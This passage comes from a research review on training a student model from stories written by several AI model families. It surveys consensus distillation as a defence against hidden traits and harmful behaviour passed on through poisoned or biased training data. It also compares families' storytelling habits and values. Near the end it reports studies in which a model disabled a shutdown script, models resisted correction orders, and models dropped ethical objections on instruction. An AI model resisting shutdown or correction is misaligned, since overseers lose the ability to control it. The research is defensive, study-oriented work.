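Both averages keep much of an increase that only one source supports. Ordinary pooled training also pushes the student toward the arithmetic mean when two sources contribute equally, unless the student can tell which source wrote the text. Under a consensus rule, the student has no single author to recognise, because every source model contributes at every token.

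The minimum rule can still fail when one source model is very confident. Suppose the first model gives "festival" 99% and the second gives it 10%. The word scores only 10%, but all other words together score at most 1%, because that is all the first model leaves for them. After rescaling, "festival" has a probability of at least 91%, compared with about 55% for a plain average. The base-relative rule would leave it at 10% if the base model also gave it 10%. So the minimum rule works best against oddities that the other sources would almost never write. A favourite plot is harder to block, because any model gives it a fair probability.

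### Prefixes, pandas and medical advice

In the first experiment, Narang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 answers each. Every answer ended with a line beginning "Joke:", which stood for the intended lesson. The answers in one set also began with "Eagle:", and those in the other began with "Topaz:". A student trained on text from the minimum rule wrote the joke line in 301 of 320 responses (94.1%) and never wrote either prefix.

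The second experiment replaced the prefixes with hidden preferences. Each source combined joke examples with number lists that the base model had written under a prompt to favour pandas or eagles. With the base-relative rule, the student wrote the joke line in 86.17% of responses. It named pandas 0.55 percentage points more often than the base model did, and eagles slightly less often. Hidden traits pass most easily when the generators share the student's base, as they did here, so this is good evidence that requiring agreement between sources can block them.

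For comparison, the researchers tried pooled training and adapter merging, which averages the weight changes from the separate fine-tuning runs. Both kept the joke line but also kept more of the prefixes and animal preferences than consensus distillation did.

The third experiment used a practical skill and a more serious fault. Four copies of Qwen2.5-7B learned to identify what a user wants from a short request. Each also trained on answers to 7,049 medical questions, and in one, two or three of the four sources these answers were harmful. The base model identified the user's intent 65.8% of the time. Students trained on text from the base-relative rule reached 86.4% to 87.5%, about the same as pooled training (85.0% to 86.4%) and merging (87.2%). The methods differed much more in how often they gave bad medical advice:

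| Bad responses out of 80 | One bad source | Two bad sources | Three bad sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Adapter merging | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Source models, minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Source models, base-relative rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student, base-relative rule | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The students gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of responses, even when three of the four sources were bad, because one good source was enough to block a change. With a single bad source, merging did about as well as consensus and is much simpler.

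Two features of the experiment helped consensus. The base model gave bad advice only once in 80 responses, so returning to its predictions was safe. The sources also agreed unusually well on the intended skill because all four trained on the same 1,122 examples of it. Sources trained on separately written story collections would agree less.

A related experiment went less well. Five of six sources gave bad medical advice, and all six taught the joke line.

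| Out of 320 medical responses | Joke line | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 280 | 28 |
| Adapter merging | 268 | 43 |
| Source models, base-relative rule | 251 | 5 |
| Student, base-relative rule | 203 | 12 |

The student gave less than half as much bad advice as the model from pooled training, but it lost more than a quarter of the jokes. The source models did better on both measures, so some of the separation disappeared when the student learned from their text. Narang and colleagues caution that they didn't fully match the conditions of the two evaluations.

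### Allowing for missing or reworded lessons

Both rules require every source to agree, so one source that omits the lesson can remove it. When Narang and colleagues deleted the joke line from one of four datasets, it disappeared from all 128 responses under the minimum rule. They then tried a *quorum*, which scores each token by its q-th highest probability among the source models. With q = 3, any three sources were enough. The source models then wrote the joke line in 104 of 128 responses, and a student trained on their text wrote it in 115. Neither the source models nor the student wrote any of the four sources' prefixes.

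A quorum also lets through any fault that enough sources share. In the medical experiment, a quorum of three gave 1, 13 and 36 bad responses out of 80 with one, two and three bad sources. The last figure is no better than the 34 from pooled training. A developer should set the quorum higher than the number of sources likely to share a fault, but no higher than the number that teach the lesson. Two closely related generators, such as the two Olmo models in Tice and colleagues' corpus, should probably count as one source.

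Sources may also teach the same behavior in different words. When one dataset introduced its joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept either marker in only 5 of 128 responses. *Semantic smoothing* raised this to 111. In this method, every source model drafts four continuations of up to six tokens at each step, and a separate model compares their meanings. If two source models draft similar continuations, each gives some extra probability to the first token of the other's draft. Three students trained on the smoothed text each kept a marker in 110 of 128 responses, with no prefixes.

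This test of meaning was easy because the program reduced any draft that began with a label to the label alone before comparing drafts. It mainly had to match words with similar meanings, such as "joke" and "humor". Two stories could both teach honesty, one through an AI system that admits a mistake to its crew and the other through one that refuses to forge a signature, but six tokens will rarely show that shared lesson.

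### Would stories leave anything to agree on?

The strictest form of consensus compares whole texts. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that draws a complete output from one model and is likely to accept it only if enough of the other models give it a similar probability. After a fixed number of rejections, the method returns nothing. When Narang and colleagues tried it, it returned nothing for all 64 requests in the prefix experiment. In the medical experiment, it answered only one or two of 80 questions under its strictest setting.

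Stories would be accepted far less often because they are longer. If two models' predictions differ by only 0.05 nats per token, the cautious figure used earlier, the differences add up to 125 nats over a story of 2,500 tokens, and the chance of accepting a typical story is about 1 in 10⁵⁴. Kalai and colleagues note that the differences might not keep adding up, since a good model tends to continue in the style of the text so far. They still expect much more agreement on short, constrained answers than on long free-form ones.

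Token-by-token consensus needs much less agreement than a shared plot does, because the source models only have to give the same next word a reasonable probability in a story already under way. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing this on fiction in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 on 3,000 stories each until the copies could reproduce them, then combined the copies token by token to prevent this. A judging model scored the combined stories' fluency at 2.15 to 2.17 on a five-point scale, the same as for each copy alone, although scores that low left little room for a decline.

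Abad and colleagues also found less copying when they replaced a plain geometric mean with a rule that gives less weight to whichever model has dominated the text so far. In the worst 5% of stories, the longest copied passages averaged 31 to 37 characters with the geometric mean and 26 to 28 with the other rule. For abstracts of mathematics papers, the figures were 163 to 342 characters and 49 to 56. The consensus rules described above treat each token separately, so one family could still shape a whole story through many small word choices, each likely enough under the other models to be accepted.

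Most stories have a few points where the plot could go several ways. Once the text says that the villagers are planning a festival, every source model will probably continue with the festival. Requiring the models to agree can therefore block that plot only at the few tokens where it begins.

A developer usually can't apply token-by-token consensus to the generators themselves, because model families divide words into tokens differently and their probabilities can't be compared directly. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) describes a workaround in which the models generate the same string of characters, and any model whose tokens cover less of it takes extra steps to catch up. The developer would also need each model's next-token probabilities, which commercial services provide only in part, if at all. Narang and colleagues tested their rules on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct,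 which returned its five most likely tokens, and Kimi K2.6, which returned up to twenty. The base-relative rule removed nearly all of a planted animal preference in both. But the sources in each test were the same model under different prompts, and the minimum rule still failed to answer 22% to 31% of the animal questions because the two sources' lists had no token in common.

The full procedure avoids these problems because all the source models are copies of the student's base. It could take stories from any family, although nobody has tested it on data from several. In the prefix and animal experiments, one Qwen model wrote all the data. But the copies would have to rewrite every story. If the student is a small model, the corpus would be in a small model's prose, and the developer would lose much of the benefit of using a better model to write the stories.

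The base-relative rule has a further problem when the stories are about AI. The base model already gave good medical advice, but the stories are meant to correct its expectations about AI. If one family's AI characters would disclose a secret and another's would keep it, the source models may predict different next words, and the rule then restores the base model's prediction. The student would therefore keep the base model's expectations on the questions where the families differ.

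These consensus rules also can't remove a bias that all the families share, because they have no way to separate it from the intended lesson.

### Which steps add to the cost?

Consensus distillation adds two steps to pooled training: fine-tuning the source models and rewriting the corpus. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading or writing one. If reading or writing a token takes 1 unit, pooled training takes 3 units per token of stories. With five families, each source model trains on a fifth of the corpus, so fine-tuning all five also takes 3 units. Rewriting with the base-relative rule takes 6, because the five source models and the base model must each process every token. Training the student takes another 3. The total is 12 units, or four times the computation of pooled training, without counting the generation of the original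 stories, which is the same for both methods.

The real multiple would be higher because models generate text one token at a time, which uses hardware less efficiently than training does. Smoothing takes far more compute. If each source model drafts 24 extra tokens at every step, the total with the minimum rule rises to about 44 times the compute of pooled training.

The first step also becomes more expensive if the developer adds the stories during midtraining. The ordinary text in the mix can't be divided among the source models in the same way, so the developer needs a separate midtraining run for each source model. This is still affordable for a small model, since five runs would add less than $500 at the earlier estimate of less than $100 each. For a commercial model, the extra runs could be a serious expense.

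### Cheaper methods for a single generator

A developer with only one generator can instead try to limit that model's imprint during training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalise the student for departing from its base model's predictions. The penalty stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. Across five models trained on number lists, the penalty cut the average gain in a planted animal preference from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. When the training data was worked solutions to maths problems, it cut the gain from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the students' maths scores improved almost as much as with ordinary training (22.2 points compared with 23.0).

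The lemma about averaging doesn't apply here, because it concerns a penalty that pulls the student towards models with the faults, whereas this penalty pulls it towards a base model that hasn't acquired them. But a developer who trains on stories wants the student to carry the characters' conduct over to new settings, and the penalty might suppress that too. In another of the experiments, students trained on French solutions got better at maths but still answered English questions in English, so they learned the skill without carrying over the style.

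Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, object that consensus distillation only stops the final student from showing a trait, while the source models still learn it. Their method applies when the generator and the student share a base model. It fine-tunes that base separately on several datasets from the generator, then looks for a change in the weights that is nearly the same each time, on the assumption that the skills vary between tasks but the generator's trait does not. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B on seven new kinds of task, this recovered planted animal preferences that nobody had named in advance. Removing the shared change suppressed them with almost no loss of performance.

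Unlike consensus, which keeps what different sources have in common, this method removes what is consistent across the datasets. If every dataset consisted of stories about honest machines, the method might remove honesty along with the imprint. A developer could instead look for the generator's trait in unrelated work, such as code and summaries, and then remove that trait from the student trained on stories.

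## Do different families write the same stories?

Pooled training and consensus distillation both need model families with different habits. Studies of machine-written fiction suggest that families write similar plots in similarly tidy ways, but differ reliably in names, wording and some storytelling devices. Mixing could therefore dilute some parts of the visible imprint much more than others.

### The artificial hivemind

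The best-known evidence of convergence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail, including versions of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests came from real conversations with a chatbot. They turned every answer into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of answers, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

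Models repeated themselves heavily. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with each pair of models averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Some answers even shared phrases. Describing a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success, though models from one family might be expected to agree. The main worry about mixing is the one Jiang and colleagues raise, that combining several models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps.

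### How similar should two answers be?

Two answers to the same request will resemble each other somewhat because they share a language, a topic and usually a length. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are therefore too easy a comparison. They used answers from 43 of the original models, all open-weight, and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. To find these pairs, they grouped the answers by their embeddings and, separately, had a language model label the main idea in each answer.

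| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |

Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 threshold. The original pairs passed it 1.9 to 3.1 times as often, so some convergence remains under the stricter comparison. But the figures in the first row come from a test of how much each model repeats itself, so they are weak evidence of whether different families agree. The typical similarity of two different ideas, which was 0.70 or 0.72 depending on the method, is more useful for that question. The least similar pairs of models, at 0.71, were about as close as answers with different ideas usually are, and the most similar pairs were clearly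 closer. This comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of models and requests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the original paper's main example. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers to a request for a metaphor about time and saw two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the comparisons in the answers from the 43 models and found a river in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and some form of weaving in 3.3%. In 750 new answers from 15 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, the river appeared in 80.5%. Both sets of answers had one dominant comparison and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. The metaphors for time were also among the least varied of those for the twelve topics they tried.

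This correction does little to reassure a developer who wants to mix families, because a corpus pooled from all three companies would still consist mostly of comparisons of time to a river. That comparison is ancient, so whether it counts as an imprint depends on what people would write. Neither team has a human sample. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They claim only that the published evidence doesn't establish that the hivemind is real.

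The study did find that changing the prompt helps. One of its five rewordings, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, increased the spread of each model's answers by 66% on a measure of how many independent directions the embeddings cover. The spread between the models' average answers rose by only 26%, and on another measure it did not rise. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A better prompt may therefore make each model's answers more varied without making the models much more different from one another.

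### The lighthouse keeper

A story gives a model many more chances to diverge than a one-sentence metaphor does. *Echoes in AI* (2025) gives an early example of one model repeating plot elements. When GPT-4 continued a short story by Franz Kafka 100 times, 16 of the continuations included a bakery as a landmark.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for such repetition across families. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model five versions of a bare request such as "Write a story." Each model wrote 5,000 stories. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words, all of them names, occupations or places. More than half mentioned a lighthouse, and about a fifth a village. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

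The families all wrote about lighthouse keepers but gave them different names. The table shows how often some of these words occur per million words. The "equal mix" column is the average of the four models' rates, which is the rate in a corpus with the same number of words from each.

| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo | Equal mix | Published novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 3,138 | 2.7 |
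| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 2,713 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 1,723 | 0.0 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 | 1,894 | 7.2 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 4,042 | 5.5 |

Mixing would cut each name to between 25% and 29% of its rate in the family that uses it most, close to the quarter expected if no other family used it. But lighthouses would still appear at 45% of Claude's rate, more than 700 times as often as in published novels. A developer who switched from GPT alone to the mixture would get three times as many lighthouses.

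A bare request probably exaggerates the problem, because a model asked for a story about an AI system on a cargo ship is less likely to write about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts but give no figures.

Hamilton and Mimno also tried to find out where the shared words come from. The village festival described earlier might have come from romance novels and film summaries on the web. The lighthouse keeper has a different source, at least in OLMo, whose training data is public. The 11 words are rare in its pretraining text, including the fiction. They are more common in the stories used in post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, though only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contain one. The share was highest in the stages that reward preferred answers. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that these stages steer models away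 from adult content and copyrighted characters towards a few safe stories. If other developers use similar data, models from a new family could write the same lighthouse stories even if their pretraining text was quite different.

### Comparing whole plots

Counting words can miss that two stories share a plot when their names differ. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared plots by asking which of two stories was closer in plot to a third. All three were written for the same prompt from a Reddit writing forum. The writers were people and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

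Human judges compared 100 sets of three stories, choosing which of two had a plot closer to that of the third, the reference story. When a model had written the reference story, they chose another model's story over a person's in 91.1% of judgments. When choosing between a second story by the same model and one by a different model, they chose the same model's in 88.9%. So the closest plots came from the same model, followed by other models and then people. D K and Hatzel then used an automated method on 53,240 sets. It agreed with the human judges 82% of the time and showed the same pattern.

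This is fairly direct evidence that mixing adds some variety in plot, since stories from different families differ more than stories from the same family. But the method only ranks similarity, so it can't show how much variety the extra families add or how much of the gap between AI and human writing they close.

Human judges also tended to find a person's story closer to a model's story than to another person's, although this result rests on only 11 sets. The automated comparisons gave the same result for the leading commercial models. D K and Hatzel think these models write something like an average story. Suppose people's stories all lie one unit from a common centre, in unrelated directions. Any two are then about 1.4 units apart, but each is only one unit from an average story at the centre. If every family writes near the centre, pooling their stories gives a corpus that is also near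 the centre.

D K and Hatzel had models take turns writing stories. Each model read all the earlier stories in its group, including those by other models, then tried to write something as different as possible. Models repeated themselves less, but their stories remained much closer to each other than to people's. This fits the result with metaphors, where rewording the prompt changed the spread of the answers more than the number of ideas. Borrowing human plots, as Hyperstition AI did, may work better.

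The human-written stories were only 200 to 300 words long, and the models also had a word limit. A longer story has more room for subplots and reversals, so model families could diverge more in a novel than in this test.

### Characters and their endings

For stories about well-behaved AI, the protagonist may matter more than the setting, because the student is meant to learn from how that character behaves. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classified the protagonists of 4,400 generated stories and 200 human ones. The generated stories came from eight models of different sizes in four families: GPT-4o-mini, three Llama models, two Phi-3 models and two Mistral models. A Llama model labelled each protagonist on eight scales from literary theory, such as whether the character changes during the story and whether the ending settles the character's fate.

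The families followed the same broad trends, and model size made almost no difference. In most stories, by people and models alike, the protagonist was consistent, fully described and easy to understand. Families may share these traits because they are common in fiction, so the agreement isn't necessarily an imprint. Human and generated stories differed most clearly in their endings, with most human stories leaving something about the protagonist unresolved and most generated stories settling everything. Models were also more likely than people to write stereotyped protagonists and to have them change during the story.

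The families differed somewhat in how stereotyped, consistent and symbolic their protagonists were, and in how often their stories resolved the ending. Mistral's protagonists, for example, were more stereotyped and less consistent, and fewer of its stories had settled endings. Mixing Mistral with another family could therefore moderate both families' tendencies.

Genre changed the results too. Only 59% of the generated science fiction and fantasy stories resolved the protagonist's fate, so this habit may be weaker in stories about AI than in romances. Endings also varied between runs of the same prompt, and only 3% of prompts received the same ending label on every run. A developer could therefore get some open endings by generating several drafts and choosing among them, without adding another model family. The labels are imperfect, though, since even the expert annotators agreed only moderately.

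*CroCoSyn* (Escouflaire, 2026) describes a collection of 25,920 film synopses, half written by Mistral-7B and half by Llama-3-8B. The prompts cover every combination of ten settings, including language, genre, temperature and the protagonist's gender, so every Mistral synopsis has a Llama counterpart written under matching conditions. Researchers could use these pairs for a cleaner comparison of the two families, checking whether both write the same villain or ending for the same prompt.

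Escouflaire has so far published only results about gender, and these combine both models' synopses. In the action films, for example, mercenaries and detectives were more often men, while hackers and journalists were more often women. The collection therefore can't yet support a claim that Mistral and Llama write the same plots. Anyone comparing the two models should also check the character data by hand, because the same Llama model wrote half of the synopses and extracted the data from all of them.

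### Recognising the author

Model families write differently enough that a trained classifier can easily tell their text apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. After training on 10,000 answers from each model, a classifier correctly identified which model had written a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

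Sun and colleagues then altered the answers to find out what gave the author away:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Shuffling the words reduced accuracy only a little, so much of the signal is in the choice of words. But accuracy also held up after paraphrasing and translation, so some of the signal must be in the choice of content. If a developer had one model rewrite every family's stories in a uniform style, the differences between families would probably remain, and the rewriting model would add its own habits to the whole corpus.

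These were chatbot answers, which often contain lists and headings that a story wouldn't have. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) studied fiction instead. The researchers took 10,272 published short stories, inferred a writing prompt from each and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 write from those prompts. The 61,608 stories averaged nearly 5,000 words, about as long as a developer's training stories might be. A language model answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often the timeline jumps and how openly the story states its moral.

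The families differ in how they tell stories as well as in wording. A classifier using only the answers about storytelling scored 68.4% at identifying which of the six sources wrote a story, while guessing would score about 17%. The score balances missed and mistaken identifications across the sources. Adding the answers about style raised it to 77.3%. Claude's plots escalated unusually little, GPT often used gossip to move the plot along, and Gemini tended to describe characters from the outside.

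Even so, the five models' stories clustered together and away from the human ones. All five models tended to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, whereas people wrote more flashbacks and morally ambiguous choices. Most stories in a mix from all five would still spell out their moral. That may suit a developer who wants the reasons for good conduct to be clear, but a student model trained on the mix may learn little about situations where the right choice is uncertain.

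### Which habits would mixing dilute?

These findings are compatible because a similarity score reflects everything that two texts have in common, including their topic, while a classifier needs only a few reliable differences to tell them apart. If every family wrote about a lighthouse keeper with a secret, the plots would be nearly identical, but a classifier could often identify the family from the keeper's name.

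Mixing should work best on the habits that distinguish families:

- favourite names and stock phrases
- devices such as GPT's gossip and Claude's flat escalation
- the degree to which characters are stereotyped, where families differ moderately

Mixing families should do much less to reduce stated morals, single-track plots and settled endings, because other families produce them too. The effective number of generators could be close to the actual number for names but only slightly above one for stated morals. This is a prediction from the pattern of results, since no study has measured these correlations against what a brief for stories about AI asks for.

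Students, meaning models trained on another model's text, readily pick up the habits that mixing dilutes best. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9% of the time. When they trained a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The source of the training text influenced these students' wording more than their own model family did. A corpus written entirely by one generator would probably leave a strong imprint of this kind.

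But the easier the families are to tell apart, the more likely a student is to keep Elias in one kind of story and Mara in another instead of blending the two habits. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right about half the time after seeing a single token. Chatbot answers often begin with a characteristic word such as "Certainly", though, so stories may take more tokens to identify.

### Would newer models be more alike?

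None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The studies by D K and Hatzel and by Russell and colleagues come closest, and the models they tested include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Jiang, Sun, Brei and Escouflaire tested older or smaller models.

Some evidence suggests that the shared habits will persist. In Schaeffer and colleagues' newer set of models, the average similarity among each model's own answers was 0.805, about the same as in the original study. D K and Hatzel also compared three versions of one OLMo model from successive stages of post-training. The first version's stories were less alike than those of the two later versions, which had also learned from preferred answers. Raising the temperature noticeably affected only the first version. If preference training causes the narrowing, newer models that go through more of it may be no more varied.

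Individual quirks may change faster. Russell and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer dashes than earlier GPT models, and a new release could also drop a favourite name. A developer would therefore need to compare the generators it plans to use, on drafts written from its own brief. This need not be expensive, since Hamilton and Mimno paid about $180 for their 20,000 stories.

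## Do different families hold the same values?

For stories about well-behaved AI, whether model families agree on what the AI should do matters more than whether they share story details such as a lighthouse. Model families rank broad values in nearly the same order, but they often differ in hard cases, such as when a user tells a model to stop or to leave out its ethical concerns. Almost all of the comparisons use answers to questions, so they suggest which differences could appear in stories but not how large they would be.

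### Choosing between two good values

The largest comparison is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Claude and OpenAI models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. One request asked for an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral lesson. Five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 answered, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured or opposed each value.

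At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. Claude's answers more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. Gemini and Grok leaned towards emotional depth and critical thinking, and OpenAI's models towards efficiency and professional excellence.

Some other values showed no clear pattern by company. For example, some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini disagreed strongly with each other in nearly 22,000 scenarios, even after the researchers thinned out similar ones.

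Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to provoke disagreement and measured the models' priorities only where disagreement was high. Their figures therefore can't show how often families would disagree over an ordinary story. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

They also gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's published rules for its models and asked whether 5,000 answers complied. Claude flagged 48% as violations or unclear cases, while the other two flagged about 36%. Any two of the three agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers, mostly because they interpreted the rules differently. Generators from different families could likewise interpret the same story brief differently, however carefully the developer words it.

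### Agreement on broad priorities

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that families hold the same values. The researchers turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions. Each action expressed a different value from a list of ten that includes benevolence, security and power. A model's profile recorded how often it chose each value. The profiles of ten models, five American and five Chinese, correlated with one another at 0.99 to 1.00, while those of 47 people in the United States correlated at −0.79 to 0.98.

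The contrast with people is partly due to sample size. Each person answered about 110 questions, while most models answered all 15,000 in five wordings. If someone chooses a value a tenth of the time, the standard error of that share is about 3 percentage points with 110 answers and about 0.25 points with 15,000. Chance alone would therefore make the human profiles vary much more than the models'. When Huang and colleagues averaged the human profiles, the result correlated at 0.99 with the models' average.

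A profile also doesn't show individual decisions. Two models could choose benevolence equally often but in different dilemmas, which is how the near-perfect correlations can coexist with the thousands of disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found. A student learns from the decisions in individual stories, so agreement on the overall ranking is limited evidence that the families would teach it the same thing.

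### Obeying, objecting and being stopped

Two studies from 2026 test newer models on behaviour closer to what the stories are meant to teach. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave models from six companies 100 requests for help with something mildly questionable, first plainly and then with an instruction to leave out ethical considerations. The models judged one another's answers without being told who had written them, and a model's votes on its own answers did not count.

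On the plain requests, Llama 3.3 rejected the framing in 77 of 100 cases and Qwen3.7-Max in 25. With the instruction, neither rejected it in any case. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 resisted the instruction with any regularity. Claude did the task while openly objecting in 17 cases and refused in 8, while GPT-5 objected in 5 and refused in 16. If these habits carried over to fiction, Claude's AI characters would more often protest but comply, GPT's would more often refuse, and Llama's might stop objecting once somebody gave an order.

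*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models accept correction, using imaginary marshmallows. In one test, the user orders the model to take one marshmallow now, although waiting would earn two. A model that obeys is exploitable. In the other, the user orders it to wait for three marshmallows, although taking them immediately would earn up to 15. Obeying here makes the model stoppable, because it gives up something it would otherwise choose. The researchers ran each test 20 times on twelve models from six providers.

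| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Mostly obeyed both orders | seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Refused the bad bargain but accepted the order to wait | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Resisted both orders | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini |
| Misread the final round | Qwen3-30B-A3B, which otherwise obeyed both |

Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the order to wait in 1 of 20 trials, and Opus 4.7 accepted it in all 20. A developer who switched between these releases halfway through writing a corpus could end up with stories from one family that teach opposite lessons about correction. The test differs greatly from writing fiction, though, and Bühler and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for ethical dilemmas or decisions with real effects.

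Families have also responded differently to shutdown orders. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts one test in which an OpenAI model often disabled the shutdown script, while Claude and Gemini models almost always let it run.

### What a model writes about its own nature

Stories about AI also suggest to the student what it is. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models more than a hundred questions about consciousness. The models consistently attributed consciousness to people and denied having it themselves. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) contrasts OLMo with Claude, whose published constitution instructs it to remain uncertain about whether it is conscious. OLMo's developers gave it no such instruction, and it described itself differently depending on how the question was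 framed. Adding Llama to a corpus by Qwen would therefore probably change little about how the AI characters describe themselves, while adding Claude might change more.

A collection of fables could show whether such differences reach fiction. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) had twelve models from five developers write animal tales with hidden meanings, on topics including human–AI coexistence and the narrator's own situation. Each model wrote for the same combinations of animals, topics and personas, 4,536 texts in all. The models often represented AI as an octopus or through images of weaving, but they differed in how often they refused to write. When given the original instructions for Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot persona in 2023, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests and GPT-4o refused 25.

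Milička and Bednářová have not yet compared the values in the fables. They leave open whether the AI characters are equal or subordinate to the human ones, and how the stories resolve conflicts between them. Because the prompts match across families, other researchers could compare the families on both questions without generating new fables.

A developer would learn more about each family's values by giving them all the same dilemmas and reading the drafts than by asking the models to describe their values. Asking is easier, but the answers are unreliable. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found an average correlation of only 0.09 between models' descriptions of their own habits and human ratings of their answers. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own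 behaviour on questions they could see. A model's predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.35 for other models' predictions about themselves.

### Shared errors

Different families also make many of the same factual mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

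Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, κ is 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every answer. Among 130 models, κ was higher between more capable models, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers.

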